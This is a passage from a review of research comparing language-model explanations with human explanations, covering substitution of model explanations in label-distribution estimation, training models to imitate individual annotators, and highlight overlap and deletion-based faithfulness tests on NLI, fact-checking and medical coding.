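The results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3 may not hold for newer models. A model that already gives varied reasons when given only the label would gain less from a list of types, and one that counts words reliably might make better use of indexed highlights. LiveNLI has more explanations per item than e-SNLI and now has reasoning types, so a new experiment could use it to compare a model's mix of types with a larger sample of human explanations.

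## Replacing human explanations and imitating individual annotators

Researchers often use human explanations for purposes such as prompting or training models. They can replace the human explanations with a model's, keep everything else the same and check whether the result changes. This substitution test needs no similarity score, and a model can pass it even if its explanations are worded nothing like the human ones.

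### Estimating how a crowd would label an item

Chen and colleagues ran such a test in *A Rose by Any Other Name*. The task was to predict what share of a large group of people would choose each label for an NLI item. They used 341 VariErr items that also appear in ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowd workers labelled each item. If 60 workers chose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction, a perfect estimate would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

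To get an estimate from a model, the researchers presented the sentence pair as a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C. A language model scores every word it could write next, and the researchers converted the scores for the three letters into probabilities. In most conditions the prompt also contained several comments, each with an explanation followed by "so I choose" and a label. Models can be biased toward a particular option letter or affected by the order of the comments, so the researchers averaged over all orders of the options and the comments.

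The comments came from three sources:

- **Human.** The four VariErr annotators supplied both the labels and the explanations.
- **Label-guided.** The labels were the annotators', but the model wrote the explanations. If three annotators chose entailment and one chose neutral, the model supplied three reasons for entailment and one for neutral.
- **Label-free.** The model wrote one explanation for each of the three labels, and the prompt used no human labels.

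The researchers gave each model its own explanations. For each label, they took either the first or the longest explanations from the model's list, and the choice made little difference.

Their main measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P(y) is the share of people who chose label y, Q(y) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the three labels. A perfect estimate scores 0. For the 60–30–10 split, an estimate of one third for each label scores 0.20. A confident estimate of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 scores worse, at 0.31, even though it ranks the labels correctly. This is because KL heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to a label that people chose.

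| Comments in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.259 |
| Human | 0.187 | 0.238 |
| Label-guided | 0.192 | 0.234 |
| Label-free | 0.252 | 0.295 |

For GPT-4o, human explanations reduced the error by 0.078, and model-generated explanations guided by human labels reduced it by 0.073. Explanations generated without human labels reduced it by 0.013, and for Llama 3 they gave worse results than no explanations. Providing one explanation for each label probably pushes the estimate towards equal probabilities for all three labels, even when nearly all annotators agree. Mixtral's error fell from 0.437 without explanations to 0.239 with human explanations and 0.238 with label-guided ones, though its estimates still tracked differences between items poorly.

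The differences for Llama 3 are small partly because the researchers converted its scores to estimates by dividing each score by the total, which seems to keep the estimates close to equal thirds. They had to enlarge the plot of those estimates threefold to make the pattern visible.

A simpler way to estimate the crowd's split would be to use the four annotators' labels directly. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, allows a fairer comparison than KL divergence because four labels often leave one option at zero. The annotators' proportions were 0.296 from the crowd's, while GPT-4o's estimates were 0.223 away with human explanations and 0.226 away with label-guided ones, so the model improved on the labels it received.

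### Replacing the explanations one by one

With Llama 3, the researchers also gradually replaced the four human explanations. As a control, they used model explanations that supported the same label but were written for a different item. The table gives the KL divergence from the crowd.

| Share of human explanations replaced | By relevant explanations | By irrelevant explanations |
|---|---|---|
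| 0% | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| 25% | 0.236 | 0.248 |
| 50% | 0.236 | 0.253 |
| 75% | 0.235 | 0.261 |
| 100% | 0.234 | 0.274 |

Irrelevant explanations made the estimates steadily worse, and a full set was worse than no comments (0.259). The model therefore responded to the content of the explanations as well as to the labels. The estimates from the two relevant sources were also close item by item, with a KL divergence of 0.004, compared with 0.029 between the estimates with human explanations and those with no comments.

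The labels attached to the explanations still accounted for much of the improvement. The researchers trained two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on Llama 3's estimates and tested them on other ChaosNLI items. RoBERTa's F1, weighted by how common each label is, was 0.522 with estimates made without explanations or labels, 0.616 with human explanations and 0.626 with label-guided ones. Irrelevant explanations, which paired the correct labels with explanations of other sentences, gave 0.599, about four fifths of the gain from human explanations. For BERT they gave about a third of the gain (0.487 without explanations or labels, 0.511 with irrelevant explanations and 0.556 with human ones). No condition supplied the labels alone, so the effects of the labels and the explanations can't be separated exactly.

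This approach relies on labels, but it can still save money on annotation because labels are cheap. The MNLI dataset has five labels for each of these items and no explanations. When Llama 3 wrote explanations for those labels, its KL was 0.242, about the same as with the VariErr labels and human explanations.

The researchers expected better explanations to give better estimates. One annotator read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 items and judged whether each described the sentences correctly and added relevant support for a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced as many human explanations as they could with ones the annotator had approved, and separately with ones she or he had rejected. The KL was 0.241 with approved explanations, 0.239 with rejected ones and 0.240 with the human originals. The rejected explanations also did slightly better on most of the other measures.

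Chen and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied. Their average similarity to one another was 0.457, compared with 0.474 for the approved ones and 0.428 for the human ones. But the differences in the results are tiny and depend on one person's judgement. The researchers also gave approved explanations the annotator's label where it differed from the model's, but let rejected ones keep their original label. The result is better evidence that the annotator's approval made no difference than that bad explanations work best.

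### Why equal usefulness doesn't show equal reasoning

This test measures each explanation only by its effect on three probabilities, and different reasons can have the same effect. For example, the two LiveNLI annotators mentioned earlier gave different reasons for rejecting "I'm so sick of summer". Written as comments, both explanations would end with "so I choose contradiction" and would probably move the estimate in the same direction. Replacing one with the other might therefore change nothing.

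The rejected explanations illustrate the same problem. If explanations that a reader considered wrong or unhelpful work as well as human ones, then equal performance doesn't show that a model's explanation is good or that it matches the human one.

The same model also wrote and read the explanations, so they may have suited it for reasons unrelated to people. For instance, a model might follow an argument more easily in its own phrasing. Giving GPT-4o's explanations to Llama 3, and Llama 3's to GPT-4o, would have tested this, but the researchers left such combinations for later work. Their result does support using model explanations in place of human ones to estimate label distributions when a few human labels are available.

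### Explanations as worked examples in a prompt

A substitution test is informative only if bad replacements would fail it. Dhaini and colleagues provide a check on this by comparing explanations from several sources with no explanations and with deliberately wrong ones. They put the explanations in worked examples, six per prompt, which show a model how to do a task before it gets a new question.

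The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The six benchmarks were e-SNLI, ECQA (commonsense questions) and four others, which covered recognising sarcasm, judging causes as a typical person would, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "True and not False", and school mathematics. Only e-SNLI and ECQA have human explanations. The other explanations came from the tested model itself or from two external models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. All the explanations justified the correct answer.

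The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and five runs.

| Benchmark | Examples without explanations | Human | Self-generated | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.753 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| e-SNLI | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.608 |
| Sarcasm | 0.587 | – | 0.556 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Boolean expressions | 0.671 | – | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.916 |
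| Causal judgement | 0.619 | – | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| School mathematics | 0.724 | – | 0.690 | 0.768 | 0.765 |

On the two benchmarks with human explanations, adding them to the examples left accuracy almost unchanged on e-SNLI and lowered it by nearly 2 points on ECQA. If human explanations don't improve accuracy, a model's explanations can match them without improving it either, so the close scores on ECQA are weak evidence that the model's explanations are a good replacement.

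On e-SNLI, explanations by o3-mini did much worse than those from the other sources, lowering accuracy by almost 12 points, though they were the best on three of the other benchmarks. A model that explains logic puzzles well can evidently be a poor substitute for human explainers on NLI.

The large gains on sarcasm and Boolean expressions probably come partly from the format. A model given examples with reasoning before each answer tends to write out its own reasoning, and that alone can help. Asking the models to think step by step, without any examples, raised their accuracy on Boolean expressions from 0.516 to 0.806.

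In the swapped tests, each example kept its question and answer but received an explanation from another example. The baseline prompts used examples that the researchers had selected by a faithfulness score, so the baseline accuracies differ slightly from those in the table. Swapping the human explanations lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on e-SNLI. On ECQA, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, so the mismatched human explanations worked about as well as the original ones.

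The models made some use of explanations on ECQA, since swapping GPT-4o-mini's explanations there lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Across all six benchmarks, swapping explanations within a benchmark lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 to 10.2 points, depending on their source, and using explanations from a different benchmark lowered it by 7.5. On the sarcasm task, however, swapping self-generated explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that models are partly robust to mismatched explanations. Each substitution test therefore needs its own control with irrelevant text, because the same kind of swap can be harmless on one benchmark and damaging on another.

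### Recognising an annotator from explanations

Replacing a whole set of human explanations treats the people who wrote them as interchangeable. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen and colleagues ask whether a model can learn to explain labels as one particular person does. This is possible only if annotators have consistent habits, so the researchers first tried to identify the four VariErr annotators from their work. They did the same with R2, a dataset in which four annotators rated how close two questions are to being paraphrases on a scale from −5 to 5 and explained each rating.

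The obstacle is that an explanation's embedding mostly reflects what the sentences are about. To reduce this, the researchers computed an embedding e₀ of the sentence pair and an embedding e₂ of the annotator's label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of e₂ that points in the same direction as e₀:

e₄ = e₂ − (e₂ · e₀) e₀

After rescaling e₄ to length 1, they trained a simple classifier on 250 items to identify the annotator and tested it on another 250. Given a single annotation, it was correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then averaged the embeddings of several annotations by the same person before classifying the average.

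| Annotations averaged | Annotator correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% |
| 20 | 92.3% |
| 50 | 96.4% |

One can think of each embedding as the sum of two parts, one reflecting the annotator's habits and the other reflecting the item. Averaging m annotations preserves the first part and shrinks the second by a factor of about √m, or about 7 for fifty annotations. R2 annotators were easier to tell apart, with 87.8% accuracy from one annotation and 100% from ten.

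The 96.4% doesn't come from the explanations alone, because the embeddings also contained the labels. The annotators favour different labels, so the mix of labels across fifty items helps identify who chose them. There were also few independent tests. The researchers drew 160 groups of fifty from each annotator's roughly 230 test annotations, so each annotation appeared in more than thirty groups on average.

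To check whether the differences were due to chance, they shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. On average, differences in the 20 writing features mentioned earlier were about six times as large with the real names as with shuffled ones. VariErr's annotators clearly have lasting habits, though the test doesn't show whether these are habits of reasoning or of phrasing.

### Training a model to imitate one person

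The researchers tried to reproduce these habits in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The simplest methods used only a prompt, which contained fifty of an annotator's past annotations, a profile of the annotator that the model had written from those annotations, or both. The next method, fine-tuning, trained a separate set of additional weights for each annotator on 251 to 282 annotations.

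Their new method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), continues training the fine-tuned model. For each sentence pair x, it takes the target annotator's label and explanation, z⁺, and those of another annotator, z⁻. On VariErr, both must have the same label, so z⁺ and z⁻ differ only in the explanation. Training raises the model's preference for z⁺ over z⁻. CAPO treats the other annotator's explanation as less typical of the target annotator, not as wrong.

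The amount by which training has changed the probability of a response z is

r(z) = log π(z | x) − log π_ref(z | x)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. The loss is

L = −log σ(β [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of z⁺ and halves that of z⁻, the difference is log 4, or 1.39, and the loss drops to 0.626. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of z⁻ falls by a larger factor.

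The table compares the methods for Qwen3 on 100 VariErr test items, with one output per item for each of the four annotators.

| Method | Label accuracy | ROUGE-L | Group confidence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 0.472 | 0.159 | 0.239 | 0.237 |
| Fifty examples | 0.535 | 0.186 | 0.344 | 0.265 |
| Profile | 0.492 | 0.131 | 0.234 | 0.240 |
| Profile and examples | 0.545 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.282 |
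| Fine-tuning | 0.638 | 0.283 | 0.845 | 0.300 |
| CAPO | 0.627 | 0.281 | 0.867 | 0.328 |

To measure group confidence, a classifier like the one above receives the averaged embedding of twenty outputs written for one annotator. The score is the average probability it gives to that annotator. Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and CAPO added little. ROUGE-L scores barely differ between the two.

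Even the trained models predicted an annotator's labels only about as well as another annotator's labels would. Kappa between pairs of VariErr annotators ranges from 0.31 to 0.41. Given how often each label occurs, this means that two annotators choose the same label roughly 60% of the time. Fine-tuning reached 63.8% accuracy.

A second group measure compares the outputs with the annotator's own work:

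Imitation score = (C(M_a) − C(M_other)) / (C(H_a) − C(M_other))

C is the classifier's average probability for annotator a. M_a is the outputs generated for that annotator, M_other is the same method's outputs for the other three, and H_a is the annotator's real annotations. A score of 0 means that M_a is no more recognisable as annotator a's work than M_other, and a score of 1 means that it is as recognisable as H_a.

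On VariErr, CAPO raised the imitation score from 0.859 to 0.888 for Qwen3 and from 0.946 to 0.964 for Llama, but the ranges for the two methods overlapped heavily when the researchers resampled the test items. The improvement was clearer on R2, where Qwen3's average across resamples rose from 0.934 to 0.973.

When trained with a variant of CAPO that also used pairs with different labels, Llama scored 1.008 on VariErr, so its outputs were slightly more recognisable than the annotators' own. A caricature would therefore score well on the group measures. Chen and colleagues accept this and say that scores above 1 mean greater recognisability, not greater authenticity.

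Model size helped more with predicting labels than with imitating individual annotators. Qwen3-235B, given a profile and fifty examples but no training, had the best label accuracy on VariErr, at 0.655, but its group confidence was only 0.542. The older Llama 3.1 70B had a lower label accuracy of 0.610 but was easier to recognise as the intended annotator, with a group confidence of 0.725.

### The single-item judge

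The last column of the table comes from a harder test. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was given one generated label and explanation, along with the four real annotations of the same item in random order and without names, and had to pick the annotation that the output most resembled. For CAPO, it picked the intended annotator 32.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 400 outputs, chance would move the result by about 2 points, so the imitation is detectable in single explanations, but barely.

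The 2.8-point gap between CAPO and fine-tuning could easily be due to chance. Repeating the comparison with the four annotations in every cyclic order gave stronger evidence of a difference for Llama, where CAPO led by 4.75 points (95% confidence interval 2.25 to 7.5).

It's hard to say how bad 32.8% is, because the study has no human ceiling. When several of the four annotators give the same label for much the same reason, as they often do, even a perfect imitation of one could resemble another just as closely. On R2, whose annotators differ more, the judge picked correctly 56% of the time. The researchers could estimate the ceiling by asking an annotator to explain the same items again months later and giving the new explanations to the judge.

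### Linking the label predictor to the explanation

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, also model the four VariErr annotators but connect the explanation more directly to a predicted label. A classifier first predicts each annotator's labels from the sentence pair, the annotator's identity and details such as age and nationality. Flan-T5 then writes the explanation. In one version, it receives the classifier's probabilities and a description of the annotator as text. In the other, called the prefixed bridge, a small network turns the classifier's internal representation into extra, non-text input for Flan-T5.

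The two versions produced explanations about equally close to the annotators' own. The text version had the higher ROUGE-L (24.5 against 24.0 out of 100), and the bridge had the higher embedding similarity (53.4 against 51.0). Differences between annotators were much larger. With the bridge, ROUGE-L ranged from 17.9 for one annotator to 34.1 for another. The test set had only 50 items, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The study also cannot show that a person's background shapes their reasons, because each of the four annotators has a unique combination of age, gender, nationality and education that identifies them as an individual.

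Sarumi and colleagues also report that modelling explanations raised the macro-F1 for label prediction from 70.5 to 92.3 with the text version and 93.9 with the bridge version. It is hard to attribute this gain to the explanations. Training the explanation model couldn't have improved the classifier, since the text version has no trainable connection to the classifier and the bridge version keeps the classifier's weights fixed. The scores are also far above the rate at which these annotators agree with one another. Some other change in the set-up, or a leak of the correct labels, seems more likely.

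One published explanation from the text version ends with the classifier's three probabilities, copied from the prompt. Neutral has the highest probability if they follow the order given in the paper, but the rest of the explanation reads like an argument for contradiction.

### Style or reasoning

Annotators have favourite phrases as well as favourite arguments, and both affect the group measures. Chen and colleagues list typical VariErr explanations in which one annotator writes "It is not clear whether", another "We do not know" and a third "No info about". All three phrases usually introduce the same type of reason in the *LITEX* taxonomy, absence of mention. A classifier could tell these annotators apart by their wording even if they always reasoned alike.

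The researchers tested for this by removing the part of the embeddings that their 20 writing features could predict. The classifier still identified the human annotators from groups of twenty 98% of the time, the same as before, so features such as length, punctuation and hedging aren't the only signal. The remaining signal isn't necessarily reasoning, though, because the features don't cover every stock phrase and the embeddings still contained the labels. For the generated explanations, removing the features reduced CAPO's advantage over fine-tuning, especially on R2. The researchers describe group confidence as a mixture of how annotators frame an issue and how they write.

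CAPO's explanations can match an annotator's reasoning or only resemble it. For the premise "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis "He's a dishonest person", the annotator wrote that bad people can be honest or dishonest. CAPO's explanation made the same point, while the fine-tuned model's missed it by saying that he could also be a good person. In another item, the premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis adds that the speaker truly thinks a prior situation shows this. The annotator objected that the premise doesn't specify what shows it. CAPO's explanation was that the premise doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. The two explanations give the same type of reason in similar wording, but the missing information is different.

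Two people preferred CAPO's explanations, but the margin over fine-tuning was small. They each judged 200 explanations per method on whether the target annotator might plausibly have written them. The first accepted 45.5% of CAPO's explanations, 43.5% of those from fine-tuning and 27.0% of those from prompting. The second accepted 46.0%, 45.5% and 45.0%, so each method beat the next by a single explanation. Both people rejected more than half of even CAPO's explanations, although groups of its outputs were almost as recognisable as the annotators' own.

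A more direct test would be to remove the labels, have a model rewrite every explanation in the same plain wording, and then try to identify the annotators again. Researchers could also sort the generated explanations by reasoning type. Hong and colleagues found that some VariErr annotators point to missing information much more often than others. A model that had learned how the annotators reason should reproduce that difference, whatever phrases it uses.

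## Comparing the words that models and people highlight

Highlights are easier to compare than free-text explanations because the model and the person choose from the same words, so researchers can count how many they both chose. In free text, a model can copy a person's phrases without making the same argument. Researchers can also delete the words the model highlighted and see whether its answer changes, which tests faithfulness without relying on human explanations.

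### Asking for words and computing them

A model asked which words mattered may list too many, or list words that aren't in the input. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared letting the model decide how many words to list with asking for exactly as many as people had marked in that text. Asking for the same number as people improved agreement with them for all five models on all three datasets, by up to 17 points out of 100. Some of the disagreement between models and people is therefore about how many words to mark.

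The alternative is attribution, which computes a score for each input word from the model's internal calculations. There are several kinds:

- **Attention** takes the model's attention weights as the scores.
- **Gradients** measure how much the score for a label would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly.
- **Input × gradient** multiplies that sensitivity by the numbers themselves.
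- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the score for the label and divides it among the words by working backwards through the network.

Suppose a model's score for "positive" is 2.0, and two units in the last layer contributed 1.5 and 0.5 of it. LRP gives the units those amounts as their relevance. If "superb" supplied two thirds of the first unit's input and "acting" one third, "superb" receives 1.0 of its relevance and "acting" 0.5. The second unit's 0.5 is divided in the same way. In a real network there are many layers between the words and the score, and the method repeats this step at each one:

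R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j's input, and the sum over k covers everything that fed into unit j. In this basic form, the total relevance stays at 2.0 from layer to layer. Language models have components that don't fit this rule neatly. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* left out LRP because no version dealt well enough with residual connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged.

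Researchers usually turn scores into a highlight by taking the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed number. Attention, gradients and LRP all require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use them on models such as GPT-4 Turbo.

### Three measures of overlap

Suppose a person and a model each mark words in the sentence "The plot was thin but the acting was truly superb", which has ten words and a positive label. The person marks "acting", "truly" and "superb", and the model marks "thin", "but", "truly" and "superb". Together they mark five different words, two of which they share.

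| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| Token F1 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) | 0.57 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) | 0.35 |

Token F1 here combines a precision of 2/4 with a recall of 2/3. F1 always equals 2I / (1 + I), where I is the intersection over union, so the two measures rank any set of highlights in the same order.

Kappa also counts the words that neither the person nor the model marked. They agreed on seven of the ten words, so the observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, they would both mark a word 0.3 × 0.4 of the time and both skip it 0.7 × 0.6 of the time, for a total of 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. If the same highlights came from a 100-word review, intersection over union and F1 wouldn't change, but kappa would rise to 0.56, because picking the same two words by luck is much less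 likely in a longer text.

Correcting for chance matters most when people mark a lot of words. If they mark 80% of a text, a random highlight of the same size has an expected F1 of 0.80 and an expected kappa of 0. An F1 score therefore needs a random baseline for comparison.

### Deleting the words, or keeping only them

The usual deletion tests come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label y for the text x, and let h be the highlighted words:

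- Comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without h)
- Sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | h alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words the model relied on should make it less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to support the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the highlight is sufficient.

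Here are some invented probabilities for the example sentence, which the model originally rates positive with a probability of 0.95.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's ("acting", "truly", "superb") | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Model's ("thin", "but", "truly", "superb") | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

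In this example, the person's highlight describes the model's behaviour better than the model's own highlight does. This can happen because the tests depend only on which words are highlighted, not on who chose them.

Many studies use a coarser version, the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the highlighted words are masked. A drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't affect the flip rate if the label stays the same.

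### Prompted words against attributions

Fayyaz and colleagues compared both kinds of highlight with human highlights on e-SNLI, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and on short biographies of medical professionals, where the task is to name the person's occupation. The table gives F1 out of 100. The first score in each pair is for the words the model listed when asked for as many as people had marked, and the second is for the best of three attribution methods.

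| Model | e-SNLI | FEVER | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1 / 46.5 | 26.2 / 38.0 | 44.1 / 40.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7 / 35.4 | 20.9 / 32.2 | 49.8 / 37.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1 / 44.6 | 28.8 / 35.3 | 60.0 / 45.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5 / – | 43.2 / – | 60.8 / – |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions tend to align more closely with people's highlights than the words models list when asked. Before fine-tuning, that holds for five of the nine comparisons. Three of those five are on FEVER, where the scores mean little because the best attribution beat random words by only 4 points and all three small models did worse than random when asked to list words. Taking the best of three attribution methods also gives attribution more chances to score higher.

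The models were also explaining the correct label, even when they would have chosen a different one. On e-SNLI, the three small models were right only 31% to 38% of the time, about the same as guessing among three labels, so many of their highlights were for a label they wouldn't have chosen. On the biographies, the same models were right 83% to 90% of the time, and for all three, the words they gave when asked matched people's highlights better than the words picked out by attribution.

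After the researchers fine-tuned the small models on each task, attribution scored higher than asking the model to list words in seven of the nine comparisons. Fine-tuning made Llama 3 much more accurate on e-SNLI, but the F1 between the words it listed when asked and the human ones fell from 43.1 to 30.0, while its input × gradient score rose from 44.6 to 49.2. Training a model to give better labels evidently doesn't teach it to list better evidence, and may make it worse at following the request.

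In the original version of *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found instead that the words models listed agreed with human highlights more closely than the words LRP selected, and were about as faithful. The expanded version covers sentiment, signs of forced labour in news articles and the checking of factual claims. It uses four openly available models, with the sentiment task in English, Danish and Italian, and measures agreement with kappa instead of F1. Agreement between models and people depended heavily on text length and task difficulty.

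Brandl and Eberle also found that attributions tended to favour structural and formatting tokens. People rarely treat a colon or a line break as evidence for a label, so such attributions will overlap little with human highlights. They could still be accurate, because a model may depend on the layout of a prompt to determine that it should answer with a label. Low overlap is therefore not a reason to reject an attribution, though it is a reason to doubt that the model and the person used the same evidence.

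### When human highlights predict the model's behaviour better

Fayyaz and colleagues then masked the highlighted words and counted how often the label changed. This time the highlights explained the label the model had predicted. The table shows the percentage of changed labels for 300 e-SNLI test items after fine-tuning.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
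| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Words the model listed | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Attention | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Input × gradient | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Words people marked | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Every word | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For Mistral and Llama 3, masking the words that the model listed changed fewer labels than masking random words. This may be partly because the lists sometimes contained fewer words than requested, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. Even so, the human highlights were a better guide to what these models depended on, although the people who made them had never seen the models.

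Human highlights usually did better than the models' highlights, but not always. Fayyaz and colleagues write that the models' highlights were consistently worse, yet gradients tied with the human highlights in one of the nine comparisons. In another, Mistral on the biographies, both gradient methods changed slightly more labels than the human highlights did (15.9% and 16.8% against 14.2%). The differences on the biographies are very small, though. For Llama 3, input × gradient changed 18.8% of labels and the model's own list changed 16.1%, a difference of about three biographies.

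Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found a similar gap. The words the models listed largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models reached their decisions. Randl and colleagues suggest that such a list is the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. For example, a model trained on many film reviews can identify which words people consider positive without any record of which ones affected its own answer.

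An experiment on food recalls in the earlier *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* fits that interpretation. Three models read the titles of 200 recall notices and sorted them into six kinds of hazard, but did so poorly, with macro-F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.36. The words they listed still correlated clearly with those that experts had marked, so a model can evidently identify the right words and still choose the wrong category.

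### Medical coding

Hospitals assign standard codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each patient's record, and auditors need to find the text that supports each code. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), an annotator with a medical degree marked the evidence for every code in 150 discharge summaries, which averaged about 1,700 tokens.

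They compared these highlights with three kinds of automatic evidence. General language models received a summary and one of its codes, and listed the supporting passages. Three specialised coding models supplied the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights. The third method used medical terms that an existing dataset had linked to codes. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A passage counts as a match only if its boundaries are the same as the annotator's. The token score gives credit for partial overlap and, in this version, ignores where the words occur in the document.

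| Source of the highlight | Exact passages | Tokens, any position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.6 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.5 | 26.0 |
| Linked medical terms | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| PLM-ICD (attention) | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| LAAT (attention) | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| CAML (attention) | 0.1 | 6.5 |

People also disagree about this task, which gives some context for Gemini's apparently low score of 37.3. A second annotator marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 summaries and matched the first with an F1 of 53.3 on tokens and 31.6 on passages.

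The attention scores are harder to interpret because much of the gap could come from the size of the highlights. The annotator marked roughly 13 tokens per code on average. If each code's highlight contained 200 tokens, even one that included all 13 would have an F1 of only about 12. In a related experiment on the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD scored about 12 with 50 tokens, although the same calculation gives a maximum of about 42. Its attention therefore does differ from the annotator's choices, but by less than the table suggests.

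PLM-ICD's highlights did much better in deletion tests. When the researchers kept only the model's top 200 tokens, 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by just 10% on the most common codes and 25% on the full set. Those tokens were nearly enough for the model on common codes, even though they matched the annotator's evidence poorly. Li and colleagues didn't run deletion tests on Gemini's highlights, which explained codes from the hospital records rather than Gemini's own predictions. The higher F1 of Gemini's highlights therefore shows only that Gemini is good at finding evidence a clinician would accept.

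A model can also raise its overlap score by learning an annotator's conventions. For five common codes, the researchers added examples of the human highlights to Gemini's prompt, and its token F1 rose on all five. It rose from 32.2 to 66.4 for high blood pressure, and from 43.3 to 54.8 for long-term use of anticoagulants, though the second result covers only 17 summaries. The examples for anticoagulants include aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs rather than anticoagulants, so a model that left them out on medical grounds would lose points.

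### What deletion tests miss

Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything the model has seen. Without the person's highlight, the example sentence becomes "The plot was thin but the was", and a model might change its answer because the sentence is ungrammatical. The random baseline roughly measures this effect. In the e-SNLI experiment, masking random words changed more than a quarter of the labels, so most of the 50% for human highlights isn't reliable evidence that those particular words mattered.

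A biased model causes the opposite problem. Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama 2 gave nearly every example in e-SNLI and FEVER the same label. Masking every word changed fewer than 2% of their answers, so no highlight could have passed the test. Fayyaz and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

Redundant evidence can also hide a word's influence. In "The acting was superb and the script was brilliant", deleting "superb" may not change a model's answer because "brilliant" is still there, even if the model used both. On the biographies, masking the human highlights changed 22.3% of Llama 3's answers after fine-tuning, down from 40.5% before, while masking the whole text still changed 73.2%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more clues, so it could reach the same answer without the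 ones people marked. Discharge summaries often mention a disease several times, along with its drugs and test results. That may be why PLM-ICD did well when given only its top tokens but lost comparatively little performance when the researchers removed them.

NLI poses a further difficulty when the reason for a label is that the premise doesn't mention something. In the earlier example of the railing and the frozen lake, the premise has no words about a lake to delete. Deleting "frozen lake" from the hypothesis changes the question, and keeping only "frozen lake" removes the premise, which the model would need to check.

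### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Researchers can avoid broken sentences by asking the model to rewrite the text so that its own answer changes, then checking whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tried this with ten models on film reviews and e-SNLI, prompting them in three ways. It measured how many of the rewrites changed the model's answer and what share of the edits fell within text that people had highlighted. The averages below, taken from the study's detailed results, cover all ten models and both tasks.

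| Request | Answer changed | Edits inside human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text | 62% | 40% |
| Rewrite it in the same conversation as the original answer | 65% | 43% |
| List the key words first, then change only those | 63% | 46% |

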